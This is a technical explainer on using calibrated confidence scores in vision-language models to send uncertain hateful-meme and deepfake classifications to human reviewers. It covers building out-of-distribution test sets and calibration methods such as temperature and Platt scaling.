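# Calibrated uncertainty in vision-language models for sending suspicious posts to human review

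## What a deferral system does

A deferral system combines a classifier with a rule for deciding which of its predictions take effect automatically and which inputs go to a person for judgment. Online platforms moderate content this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how Facebook and other platforms use an algorithm to filter out inappropriate content that is easy to detect and have a team of moderators screen the rest.

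The classifiers are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together. Their inputs keep changing as people invent meme formats and companies release new image generators. An input from a source that differs from the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a classifier can be wrong about such inputs with high confidence. The deferral rule therefore needs a score that reflects how reliable each prediction is.

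Chow studied the trade-off between accuracy and rejection in 1970. If every rejection carries a fixed penalty c and every error a penalty of 1, the classifier should predict only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener developed this into selective classification, the study of how many inputs a system must leave unanswered to reach a target accuracy, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts. Learning to defer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records of a human expert's decisions.

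### One post through the system

*GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of hateful memes with a photo of a skunk and the caption "Love the way you smell today". The photo and caption are each harmless, but together they make an insult.

An image encoder turns the photo into a vector of 512 numbers, $v_I$, and a text encoder turns the caption into another, $v_T$. The simplest classifier that Guo and colleagues build averages the two vectors and multiplies the result by a trained matrix $W$ with two rows:

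$$h = \frac{v_I + v_T}{2}, \qquad z = W h.$$

The two entries of $z$ are the logits, raw scores for "hateful" and "benign". The softmax function converts them into class probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the logits are 0.4 for hateful and 0 for benign, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the model predicts "hateful".

Next, the system needs a confidence score, a number that is higher when the model's prediction is more likely to be right. The simplest choice is the largest class probability, here 0.60. Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.40. The system compares the confidence score with a threshold, say 0.70. Because 0.60 is below the threshold, the system abstains, meaning that it does not act on its prediction, and escalates the post by sending it to a human reviewer. If the confidence score had been 0.93, the system would have removed the post without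 human review.

Two quantities describe what a threshold $\tau$ does to the whole stream of posts. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, write them as

$$C(\tau) = \Pr[s(X) \ge \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \Pr[\hat y \ne y \mid s(X) \ge \tau].$$

$C$ is coverage, the share of inputs that the system decides automatically. $R$ is selective risk, the error rate among those automatic decisions. To reach a coverage of 95%, an operator can score 10,000 recent posts and set the threshold at the 9,500th highest score. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require labels, but measuring selective risk does, because someone has to determine which decisions were wrong.

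A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its error ranking. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions made at 80% confidence are right. Error ranking is how well the score places wrong predictions below right ones, whatever its numerical values. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. A threshold set by coverage uses only the ranking, but anyone who reads a score of 0.60 as a 40% chance of error is relying on calibration.

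### Two kinds of vision-language model

The skunk meme went through a dual encoder, a model with separate encoders for images and text that map both into one shared space. The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs in each batch and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

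Developers can train a classification head on CLIP's vectors, as above, or use CLIP "zero-shot", without further training. For zero-shot use, they write a description of each class and compare the image with each description. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) used "a meme" and "a hatespeech meme". The logit for class $k$ is $\gamma$ times the cosine similarity between the image and the description, and $\gamma$ is 100 for the CLIP models that Sahoo and colleagues test. Similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 become logits of 26 and 25, and the softmax gives the first class a probability of 73%. A gap of 0.03 would give 95%. The probability depends heavily on $\gamma$, which was fixed when CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to detect hate speech.

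The plain averaging head is a poor detector. AUROC is the chance that a random hateful meme scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the Hateful Memes dataset, Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.49 for the plain head and 0.66 for their improved version. Better training helps a good deal. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.80 for a fine-tuned CLIP and 0.87 for a version that also learns from similar memes retrieved during training.

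A dual encoder exposes everything a deferral rule could use, both the vectors and the logits. From the logits, an operator can take the largest probability, the margin between the top two logits, or the largest logit. Unlike the largest logit, the margin doesn't reflect how strongly the image matches any of the descriptions at all. The choice of score matters even when it changes no predictions. Sahoo and colleagues tested three encoders on photos of birds against land or water backgrounds, at a target coverage of 80%. With the margin, coverage of the worst-served group of images fell 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. With the largest logit, the shortfall was only 4 to 6 points, but errors among the accepted images rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second photo collection, the largest logit raised error by about 4 points and narrowed the coverage gap less, or not at all. Neither score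 is better in general, and these results come from photos rather than memes.

Generative VLMs work differently. They read the image, the text and an instruction, and write an answer. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) asks the model whether a meme is hateful and demands Yes or No. Before it produces the first word, the model computes a logit for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, keep the logits of the two permitted labels, unsafe (U) and safe (S), and discard the rest:

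$$p_U = \frac{e^{z_U}}{e^{z_U} + e^{z_S}}.$$

The result looks like the output of a classification head, and a moderation system can set a threshold on it to block a post or send it to review. But it is unreliable as a probability. Weng and colleagues tested seven models on two safety benchmarks, using a prompt of middling quality for each combination, and found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

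An operator with access to a generative model's weights can read its logits and internal vectors. The best system from Mei and colleagues puts a classification head on the model's last hidden state and is right on 82.1% of Hateful Memes, against 78.6% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. A company's interface may return only text. *MemeCLIP* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4, reached through Microsoft Copilot, had to reply with 0 or 1. Such replies are enough to measure accuracy but provide no score for ranking posts. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) note in *SIEVES* that methods built on token probabilities or internal vectors can't be used with current commercial models when the interface withholds them. The operator can still ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests this on brain scans, reports that earlier research found such statements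 often overconfident and only weakly able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Maximum class probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest class probability as the baseline that other scores should beat. It ranked errors well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a random correct prediction outscored a random wrong one 93% of the time. But the wrong predictions had an average probability of 80%, so the probabilities themselves were misleading. A handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

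The reason is that an ordinary classifier computes confidence from an input's distance to the decision boundary, without using its distance to the training data (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*). With two classes, the larger probability is $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the margin between the logits. The skunk meme's vector has a margin of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. If that vector is multiplied by ten, a linear head without a constant term gives a margin of 4 and a probability of 0.98, even if no training post lies nearby.

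*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a general form of this for networks built from piecewise linear parts, where scaling up almost any input drives the confidence towards 100%. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. The theorem also does not cover CLIP, whose encoders are not piecewise linear and whose vectors all have length 1. Models can still be overconfident where the theorem does not apply, because an unfamiliar input only has to land on the far side of a boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares the features separating the two animals.

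Liu and colleagues derive what a classifier should output instead to limit its worst possible loss. The result is a weighted average of the classifier's own probabilities and equal probabilities for every class, where the weight on its own probabilities is the chance that the input belongs to the training domain. A post with a 95% "hateful" prediction and a 40% chance of belonging to the domain would get 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. The 40% is hard to obtain because the class probabilities do not provide it.

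### Three questions behind one score

An operator may want a score to indicate whether a prediction is wrong, whether the input is unfamiliar, or whether people would disagree about the input. One of these can easily be true without the others.

- Suppose the classifier marks the skunk meme benign. The prediction is wrong, although animal photos with captions fill the training data and reviewers agree that the joke is an insult.
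- A picture from an image generator released last week carries an ethnic slur as its caption. The input is unfamiliar, but the slur decides the case: the classifier gets it right and no reviewer hesitates.
- A joke about a politician's faith, in a format years old, splits five reviewers three to two. People disagree, while the input is familiar and the prediction matches the majority label.

The last two cases correspond roughly to data uncertainty and model uncertainty, which *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes in text moderation. Data (or aleatoric) uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input or its label, for instance because raters understand a comment or the guidelines differently. Model (or epistemic) uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as not knowing a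 newly coined word. More training data could remove model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

Maximum class probability does not reliably distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues studied photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers were unusually uncertain about these photos, even though they came from the same source as the training data. Uncertainty scores separated them from images unlike the training data with an AUROC of only about 0.6. By contrast, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on distance to the training data were better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar medical images but worse at detecting wrong predictions. Both results come from image classifiers that did not use captions, but the reasoning behind them does not depend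 on that.

For moderation, the most important question is whether the model is likely to be wrong about a post, because human review changes the outcome only when the model is wrong. The model's confidence may mean little when a post is unlike its training data. If people are likely to disagree about a post, a single reviewer may not settle the case.

### The running example

Later calculations use one imaginary platform. It receives 10,000 posts a day, and its model is right on 92% of them, so the model makes 800 errors a day. Its reviewers can judge 500 posts a day, so review capacity, the share of inputs that reviewers have time to judge, is 5%. If reviewers use all of that capacity, coverage is 95%.

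The system still has to select which 500 posts to send. Review efficiency is the share of escalated posts that the model would have got wrong. The table gives two limiting cases, random selection and perfect selection, and assumes, as Kivlichan and colleagues do, that reviewers never make mistakes.

| | 500 posts chosen at random | 500 posts chosen perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors among the escalated posts | 40 | 500 |
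| Review efficiency | 8% | 100% |
| Errors left among 9,500 automatic decisions | 760 | 300 |
| Selective risk | 8% | 3.2% |

Even a perfect score leaves 300 errors, because there are more errors than reviews. A real score falls somewhere between the columns.

The 92% accuracy is close to what Kivlichan and colleagues measured for a plain BERT model, a text-only classifier, on Wikipedia comments. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, since fewer than 10% of those comments are toxic and a rule that passed everything would be right on about 90%. It is also optimistic for memes, where Mei and colleagues' best system reached 82.1%. At that accuracy, the same platform would have 1,790 errors a day with the same 500 reviews.

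## Building test sets of unfamiliar memes and deepfakes

The error counts in the running example hold only for posts like those used to measure the 92% accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the platform's posts are in formats missing from the model's training data, and the model is right on 60% of those. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 88.8%, and the model makes 1,120 errors a day instead of 800. To measure this drop, the operator needs a test set that includes unfamiliar posts and labels them as unfamiliar.

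Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random fifth of their labelled data. The test posts then share templates, jokes and image generators with the training set, so the test measures performance on familiar content. To measure performance on new content, developers need to keep a whole category of posts out of the training set and test on it.

### Kinds of novelty

| What is new | What to hold out | What a random split leaves in the training set |
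|---|---|---|
| Template (the reused picture or layout) | Every meme made from certain templates | The same picture with other captions |
| Slang or symbol | Every post after a given date | Other posts that use the new term |
| Event or target group | Every post after a given date, or all memes about one event or group | Other jokes about the same event or group |
| Caption that changes the meaning of a familiar image | The original meme together with all its altered versions | The same picture or caption, often with the opposite label |
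| Image generator | Every image from one generator | Images with the same generator's traces |
| Compression or editing | Every file from one source, such as screenshots from one app | Files that went through the same processing |

A random split can leak a lot when memes share a template. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 500 base memes, one for each of ten target groups. If a developer put a random 80% of these memes in the training set, practically every test meme would have another version there. Even with only 10% in the training set, about 61% of test memes would (1 − 0.9⁹). Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this leakage by keeping all ten versions of a meme on the same side of the split.

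A date split suits new slang and symbols because nobody can list them in advance. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes memes from Minecraft players that express violence with the game's "Creeper" monster and ignition tool instead of ordinary weapons. A date split covers every kind of novelty at once, but it doesn't show which kind caused an error, so it works best alongside splits that isolate one kind. If a large model's pretraining data runs past the cut-off date, it may already include the "new" memes, and outsiders can rarely check.

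### Benign confounders

Facebook launched the Hateful Memes Challenge in 2020 to encourage the development of models that interpret image and text together. Many of its hateful memes come with a benign confounder, a minimally changed copy with the opposite label. For example, the caption "Love the way you smell today" is an insult on a picture of a skunk, but replacing the skunk with a rose makes it a compliment. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) calls the rose version a text confounder because it shares its text with the original. An image confounder keeps the image and changes the text, for example by captioning the skunk "Seen on my walk this morning".

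The skunk and rose memes have the same caption, so a model that reads only captions gives both the same label and the same confidence. Exactly one of those labels is right, but a confidence score based only on the caption can't rank the wrong prediction below the right one. Confounders therefore test the confidence score as well as the label.

The 8,500 training memes include 3,200 benign confounders and 3,050 hateful memes, of which 1,750 are hateful through their text or image alone. The final test set of 2,000 memes is harder. All 729 of its hateful memes are hateful only through the combination of image and text, and 674 of the harmless ones are confounders designed to fool an existing model, VisualBERT. Lippe and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the training set and noticed that they did poorly on text confounders in particular. Showing the models those examples more often improved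 their performance on them.

Paired memes can also leak information, because anyone who finds two test memes with the same caption can guess that their labels differ. *Memes in the Wild* reports that the Challenge's winning team exploited a statistical bias created by the way Facebook generated the dataset. An evaluation should therefore score each meme without access to the rest of the test set.

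Accuracy on Hateful Memes has risen since then. *Learn Before You Judge* reports 83.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model after three stages of training, compared with 63.4% for the same model without training on the task. Much of that gain could be specific to the dataset, so it is important to test on other memes too.

### Memes from Pinterest

*Memes in the Wild* (2021) was an early test on unfamiliar memes. It collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest, where a system has to read the caption from the image with optical character recognition (OCR). Facebook had constructed its memes by pairing images with captions, and it supplied each caption as text. An automatic classifier labeled about 15% of the Pinterest memes as text on a plain background and 7% as screenshots, two formats that Facebook's set left out.

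The researchers then tested models trained on Hateful Memes against a Pinterest sample that matched one of Facebook's development sets in size and share of hateful memes. They measured F1, which combines the share of hateful memes that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best of three models that combined image and text scored 0.50 on Facebook's memes with the supplied captions, 0.47 on the same memes with OCR captions, and 0.38 on the Pinterest memes, also with OCR captions. The paper reports a 12-point drop, which includes the effect of switching from supplied captions to OCR. With OCR captions on both sets, the drop is 9 points.

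Other models' scores did not drop. A classifier trained only on CLIP's image vectors scored 0.56 on Facebook's memes and 0.57 on Pinterest's. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's pretraining on images from across the internet. The comparison is also rough because the two sets were labelled differently. People labelled Facebook's memes using a written definition, while a Pinterest meme counted as hateful if it turned up in a search for a phrase such as "sexist memes". Some of the 9-point drop may come from this difference rather than from unfamiliar memes.

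### Twitter memes from 2025, by quarter

Jiang and colleagues tested change over time more directly. They crawled memes posted on Twitter in 2025 and randomly chose 500 from each quarter, 400 to build a detector and 100 to test it. Three researchers with experience in the field labelled every meme. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86.

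The experiment compares detectors built from memes from the same quarter as the test memes with detectors built from the previous quarter's. One detector is the fine-tuned, retrieval-based system from Mei and colleagues that reached 82.1% on Hateful Memes. The others are two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, tested with and without the RepMD method. RepMD analyses past memes that models misjudged, works out the steps someone might have taken to design them, and gives the model the steps relevant to each new meme, without changing the model's weights.

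| Accuracy on the test quarter (%) | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues' system, same quarter | 44.9 | 51.5 | 55.2 |
| Mei and colleagues' system, previous quarter | 31.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| GPT-4o with RepMD, same quarter | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| GPT-4o with RepMD, previous quarter | 65 | 65 | 78 |
| Doubao alone | 65 | 65 | 65 |
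| Doubao with RepMD, same quarter | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Doubao with RepMD, previous quarter | 80 | 80 | 85 |

The fine-tuned system lost 11 to 14 points when its examples were one quarter old, while the models guided by RepMD lost almost nothing. Rows are best compared within a column, because comparisons across columns mix the effect of time with the difficulty of each quarter's memes. GPT-4o, for instance, rose from 50% to 65% without any new examples.

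With 100 test memes and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so GPT-4o's apparent 5-point gain from older memes could easily be chance. Oddly, Doubao's results are identical in the two conditions for all three quarters. The fine-tuned system was right only 31% of the time on a yes-or-no task, so reversing its answers would make it right 69% of the time. Novelty alone wouldn't normally cause this, so part of the problem may be how its training or labels fitted this dataset.

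A larger experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Jiang and colleagues divided an existing meme collection into five types (racism, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and toxicity) and tested models on each type using examples only from the other four. Three purpose-built detectors lost an average of 19.5 points of accuracy compared with when they had examples of the same type, while four general-purpose models with RepMD lost about 2 points.

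### Which types of meme models misjudge

A date split can show that accuracy fell, but not which memes caused the drop. The FBHM benchmark, from May 2026, sorts its 5,000 memes into 25 types by the technique they use, such as misspelling, sarcasm or a visual metaphor. Each type appears with all ten target groups, so a developer can tell whether a model's errors come from sarcasm or from memes about one group.

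Models that did well on Hateful Memes did badly on FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. Qwen-3, an open-weight model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes, scored 74 on that dataset but 46 on FBHM. GPT-5-mini, which was not fine-tuned, dropped from 74 to 50. Two thirds of the FBHM test memes are hateful, so flipping a coin would score about 49 and calling every meme hateful would score 40. Another model, Pixtral, scored 42 with an accuracy of 65%, close to the results of calling every meme hateful.

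Bhaskar and colleagues grouped the errors of Qwen-3, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Among the hateful memes that models missed, three patterns stood out:

- Codes stand in for words, as when a meme refers to white and black people by the colour codes FFFFFF and 000000, or hides a slur in an algebraic formula.
- A second line reverses a decent statement, for instance by adding that it is "opposite day".
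- Sympathetic wording carries an insult, such as a doctor's diagnosis that the patient suffers from not abusing a certain group enough.

For Qwen-3 and GPT-5-mini, the most common false alarms were harmless memes with jumbled capitals or odd spelling. Bhaskar and colleagues think the distortion hides the friendly part of the message from the model but not the name of the group mentioned. Models also flagged ironic praise and counterspeech, which uses the vocabulary of the hate it criticises. Across the harmless contrast types, Qwen-3 was right only 24% to 36% of the time, even with 32 labelled examples in its prompt.

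Despite these errors, the models may be capable of understanding such memes. Bhaskar and colleagues added small vectors to Qwen-3's internal activations, trained on 500 memes made from 50 base images, and its macro-F1 rose from 46 to 73. The test set used different base images but the same types of meme. The result therefore shows that a model can learn these types from a few hundred examples, but not how it handles a type it has never seen.

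A deferral rule that sends posts to human review when small changes flip the prediction would miss many of the best adapted model's false alarms. One annotator examined 50 of the model's false alarms and 50 of the hateful memes it had missed, while software hid parts of the image or text to see whether the prediction changed. For 31 of the false alarms, no single change altered the prediction, so the rule would not send them to review. It would do better on missed hate, where hiding part of the image or part of the text could each correct the prediction in 27 of 50 cases.

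### Leaks between deepfake datasets

Deepfake researchers often test a detector on a dataset it was not trained on. This is stricter than a random split, but the training and test datasets may still share material. Collins, Li and Nguyen audited this problem in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (November 2026), using 22 datasets of face swaps, lip-syncing and similar fakes. Their detectors judge video without captions.

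A fake video usually starts from a real one, and different datasets often use the same real videos or show the same people. The versions of Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity deepfakes, share both videos and people. If a developer trains a system on two versions and tests it on the third, the test set will contain faces and recordings from the training data.

Collins and colleagues studied how this affects systems that combine several detectors. They took four detectors already trained on one older dataset and combined their outputs in different ways. A router weights the detectors separately for each video, while feature fusion trains a new classifier on the detectors' internal vectors. The researchers compared the router with a plain average of the detectors' scores, and feature fusion with an average weighted by each detector's reliability. The table gives the AUROC gains in percentage points.

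| Data held out from training the combination | Router over plain average | Feature fusion over weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | +0.36 | +3.71 |
| One dataset | +0.16 | +1.19 |
| One family of related datasets | −0.07 | +0.28 |

Neither gain in the last row is statistically significant. The complex methods' advantage shrank as the researchers removed shared material, so most of that advantage came from leakage. The four detectors were fixed beforehand and the split affected only the systems that combined them, so the audit does not show that the detectors' own scores were inflated.

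Another common test holds out one manipulation method, such as one kind of face swap, but keeps the rest of its dataset in training. On this test, feature fusion appeared to perform better by 2.57 points. The test changes both the training data and how scores are grouped for averaging, so Collins and colleagues varied the two separately. When the rest of the dataset stayed in training, the gain was above 2 points and statistically significant in all 12 comparisons under either grouping. The gain was never significant when whole families were held out.

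After their first analysis, the researchers also checked for overlap between their dataset families and found that 48 of the 178 real videos in Celeb-DF's second version appeared unchanged in DFDM, a dataset they had treated as independent. They moved DFDM into the Celeb-DF family and recalculated every result. Before the correction, one of three training runs had shown a significant gain for feature fusion. They then grouped the datasets into families in other plausible ways and removed the detectors' original training dataset from the evaluation, and their conclusions held.

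The reliability-weighted average had an AUROC of 0.949 across families, but its score ranged from 0.896 on the Deepfake Detection Challenge data to 0.990 on FakeAVCeleb. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught about 65% of fakes.

The 22 datasets contain mostly older kinds of fake. Collins and colleagues leave the effects of social media compression to future work, along with fakes from diffusion models, the technique behind many current image generators. An operator who cares about either has to build their own test. One way is to make images of the same subjects with several generators and hold out every image from one of them. Real and fake images should go through the same resizing and compression. If the real photos are all JPEGs and the fakes are all PNGs, a detector can score well by recognising the file format and fail once a platform re-encodes both.

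### A checklist

1. Look for duplicates before splitting. Remove exact copies, and use image and text similarity to put near-copies into groups that stay together. Don't delete near-copies with different labels, because they may be benign confounders.

2. Divide the groups into four sets, for training the model, calibrating its confidence, choosing the threshold and final testing. If the same posts serve for calibration and threshold choice, the error rate at the chosen threshold will look too low. With a year of data, the model could train on January to June, and the other three sets could come from July, August and September onwards.

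3. Reserve some novelty for the test set alone. If posts from a new generator help to set the threshold, that generator is no longer new. A developer can use one held-out generator to choose the threshold and another for the final test.

4. Include a random sample of the posts that the classifier will actually receive, so that the share of hateful posts is realistic. Imagine a classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of all posts are hateful, 89% of its flags are correct. If 5% are hateful, only 30% are. The right share depends on where the classifier sits. Bhaskar and colleagues defend their two-thirds share on the grounds that earlier filters concentrate likely violations in review queues. Developers can correct calibrated probabilities for a different share, but they need to know what it is. Rare kinds of novelty belong in a separate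 set with its own results.

5. Get at least three independent labels per post and keep the individual votes as well as the majority. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 5% errors. The votes also identify posts on which reviewers are likely to disagree.

6. Count independent groups when judging whether the test set is large enough. With 2,000 unrelated automatic decisions and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1 point either way. The 4,500 test memes in FBHM come from only 450 base images, so they carry less information than 4,500 unrelated memes would.

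## Calibrating a classifier's confidence

The checklist calls for setting aside some labelled posts to calibrate the model's confidence. An evaluator compares the model's probabilities for those posts with how often its predictions were right, then adjusts how logits are converted to probabilities, without changing the classifier itself.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The evaluator sorts posts into bins by confidence and computes the average confidence and the accuracy of each bin. If the model is calibrated, the two match, so the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident. With two classes, the bins start at 0.5 because confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, which can't be lower than that. The table shows invented results for 1,000 posts from the running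 example, of which the model classifies 92% correctly.

| Confidence | Posts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The diagram would not show that four fifths of the posts sit in the last bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the posts:

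$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of posts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of posts. The ECE for the table is 0.026, or 2.6%.

The result depends on how the posts are binned. Suppose the last bin held 100 posts at 0.92 confidence, of which the model classified 98 correctly, and 100 at 0.98, of which it classified 92 correctly. Average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.95, so the gap would be zero even though both groups are miscalibrated. Narrower bins would reveal this but hold fewer posts, and a bin of ten posts with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that bins with equal numbers of posts give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The number of bins can also matter when a model uses only a few confidence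 values. When GPT-5.2 stated its confidence on a 0–100 scale, mostly with values such as 95 and 100, moving from 10 bins to 20 changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value, according to *Rescaling confidence* (2026). Small samples can reverse a comparison between models. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated model had a higher ECE than a mediocre one.

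More data does not remove the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a proof that no method can estimate the true error reliably for every possible model, however large the sample, because accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring confidence values. They propose an alternative without bins. The evaluator sorts the posts by predicted probability $p$, subtracts each $p$ from the outcome $y$ (1 or 0), multiplies each difference by its neighbour's and averages the products:

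$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}).$$

If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products of neighbouring differences tend to cancel, so their average is close to zero. If its probabilities are too high in some range, the differences there are negative on average, so their products are positive on average. The measure approximates a squared version of ECE, so its values aren't comparable with the 2.6% above. In Chatterjee and Barber's experiments, it was closer to the squared error than binned estimates were.

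Even an exact ECE does not measure whether the scores are useful. If 10% of posts are hateful, a model that labels every post harmless with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero. But it catches no hate, and its identical scores give an operator no way to choose posts for review.

### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two other metrics score each post separately and need no bins. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that post $i$ is hateful, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average squared difference, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

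$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln P_i(y_i).$$

If a classifier gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful and the post is hateful, the Brier score for that post is 0.01 and the NLL is 0.11. If the post is harmless, they are 0.81 and 2.30. If the probability of the wrong class rises to 0.9999, the Brier score is almost 1, its maximum, but the NLL is 9.2. NLL has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled posts can dominate the average NLL.

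Both metrics are "proper", meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. They also reward a model for telling the classes apart. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) compares two calibrated classifiers on data split evenly between two classes. One always predicts 50%, while the other predicts either 80% or 20%. ECE is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16.

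From a lower proper score alone, an evaluator can't tell whether calibration or discrimination improved. Scores also aren't comparable across datasets with different shares of hate. If 2% of posts are hateful, a model that gives every post a 2% probability of being hateful earns a Brier score of 0.02, which looks much better than 0.16. An evaluator therefore needs ECE or a reliability diagram alongside a proper score.

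### Temperature scaling

The most common correction uses a single number, the temperature $T$:

1. Run the finished classifier on the calibration set and keep its logits.
2. Divide every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the calibration set.
4. Use that $T$ for all later posts.

With two classes, the confidence becomes $1/(1+e^{-\delta/T})$, where $\delta$ is the margin between the top logit and the other one, and $T$ is the temperature. If the logits are 4 and 0, the original confidence is 0.98. A temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers the confidence to 0.88, while a temperature below 1 would raise it. If every calibration post had a margin of 4 and the model were right on 88% of them, the fitted temperature would be almost exactly 2.

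Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that a large image classifier kept growing more confident after it had learned nearly all its training examples. During that phase, its test error fell from 29% to 27% but its NLL on the same test data got worse, so it became more accurate but less well calibrated. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a similar classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes. It also cut ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% for a text classifier on movie reviews labelled positive or negative. None of these models combined images with text.

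A single temperature can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. Suppose a temperature of 2 calibrates the posts with a margin of 4, but the model is right on 73% of posts with a margin of 1, which already matches the softmax confidence. The second group then needs a temperature of 1, so any single temperature is wrong for at least one group.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second number. For a single logit $z$ in favour of "hateful", it computes

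$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

and fits $a$ and $b$ on the calibration set, again by minimising NLL. The constant $b$ can correct a lean towards one class. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a logit of 4 gives a hateful probability of 0.73, while a logit of −4 gives a harmless probability of 0.95. Both predictions started at 0.98. Platt scaling can also change predictions: a logit of 1 becomes −0.5, so the post is now harmless.

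Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It fits a staircase to the calibration data by merging neighbouring groups that are out of order. If equally large groups with rising scores contain 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% hateful posts, the middle two merge into one step at 25%. Because the method is so flexible, it needs more data, and Guo and colleagues found that it did worse than temperature scaling in 14 of their 15 tests on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100 it left the classifier above with an ECE of 5.0%. It also gives every post on a step the same score, so an operator who can review only some of them must break the tie with the original score.

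### The same 500 posts

With two classes, temperature scaling does not change which posts go to review. The confidence $1/(1+e^{-\delta/T})$ rises with the margin $\delta$ at any temperature $T$, so ranking posts by confidence is the same as ranking them by margin. The platform in the running example would send the same 500 posts to its reviewers before and after scaling, and it would make the same errors on the other 9,500.

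The threshold has to change when the scores are scaled. At a temperature of 2, an old score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. An operator who scales the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.90 will escalate every post that used to score between 0.90 and 0.988, which may overwhelm the reviewers.
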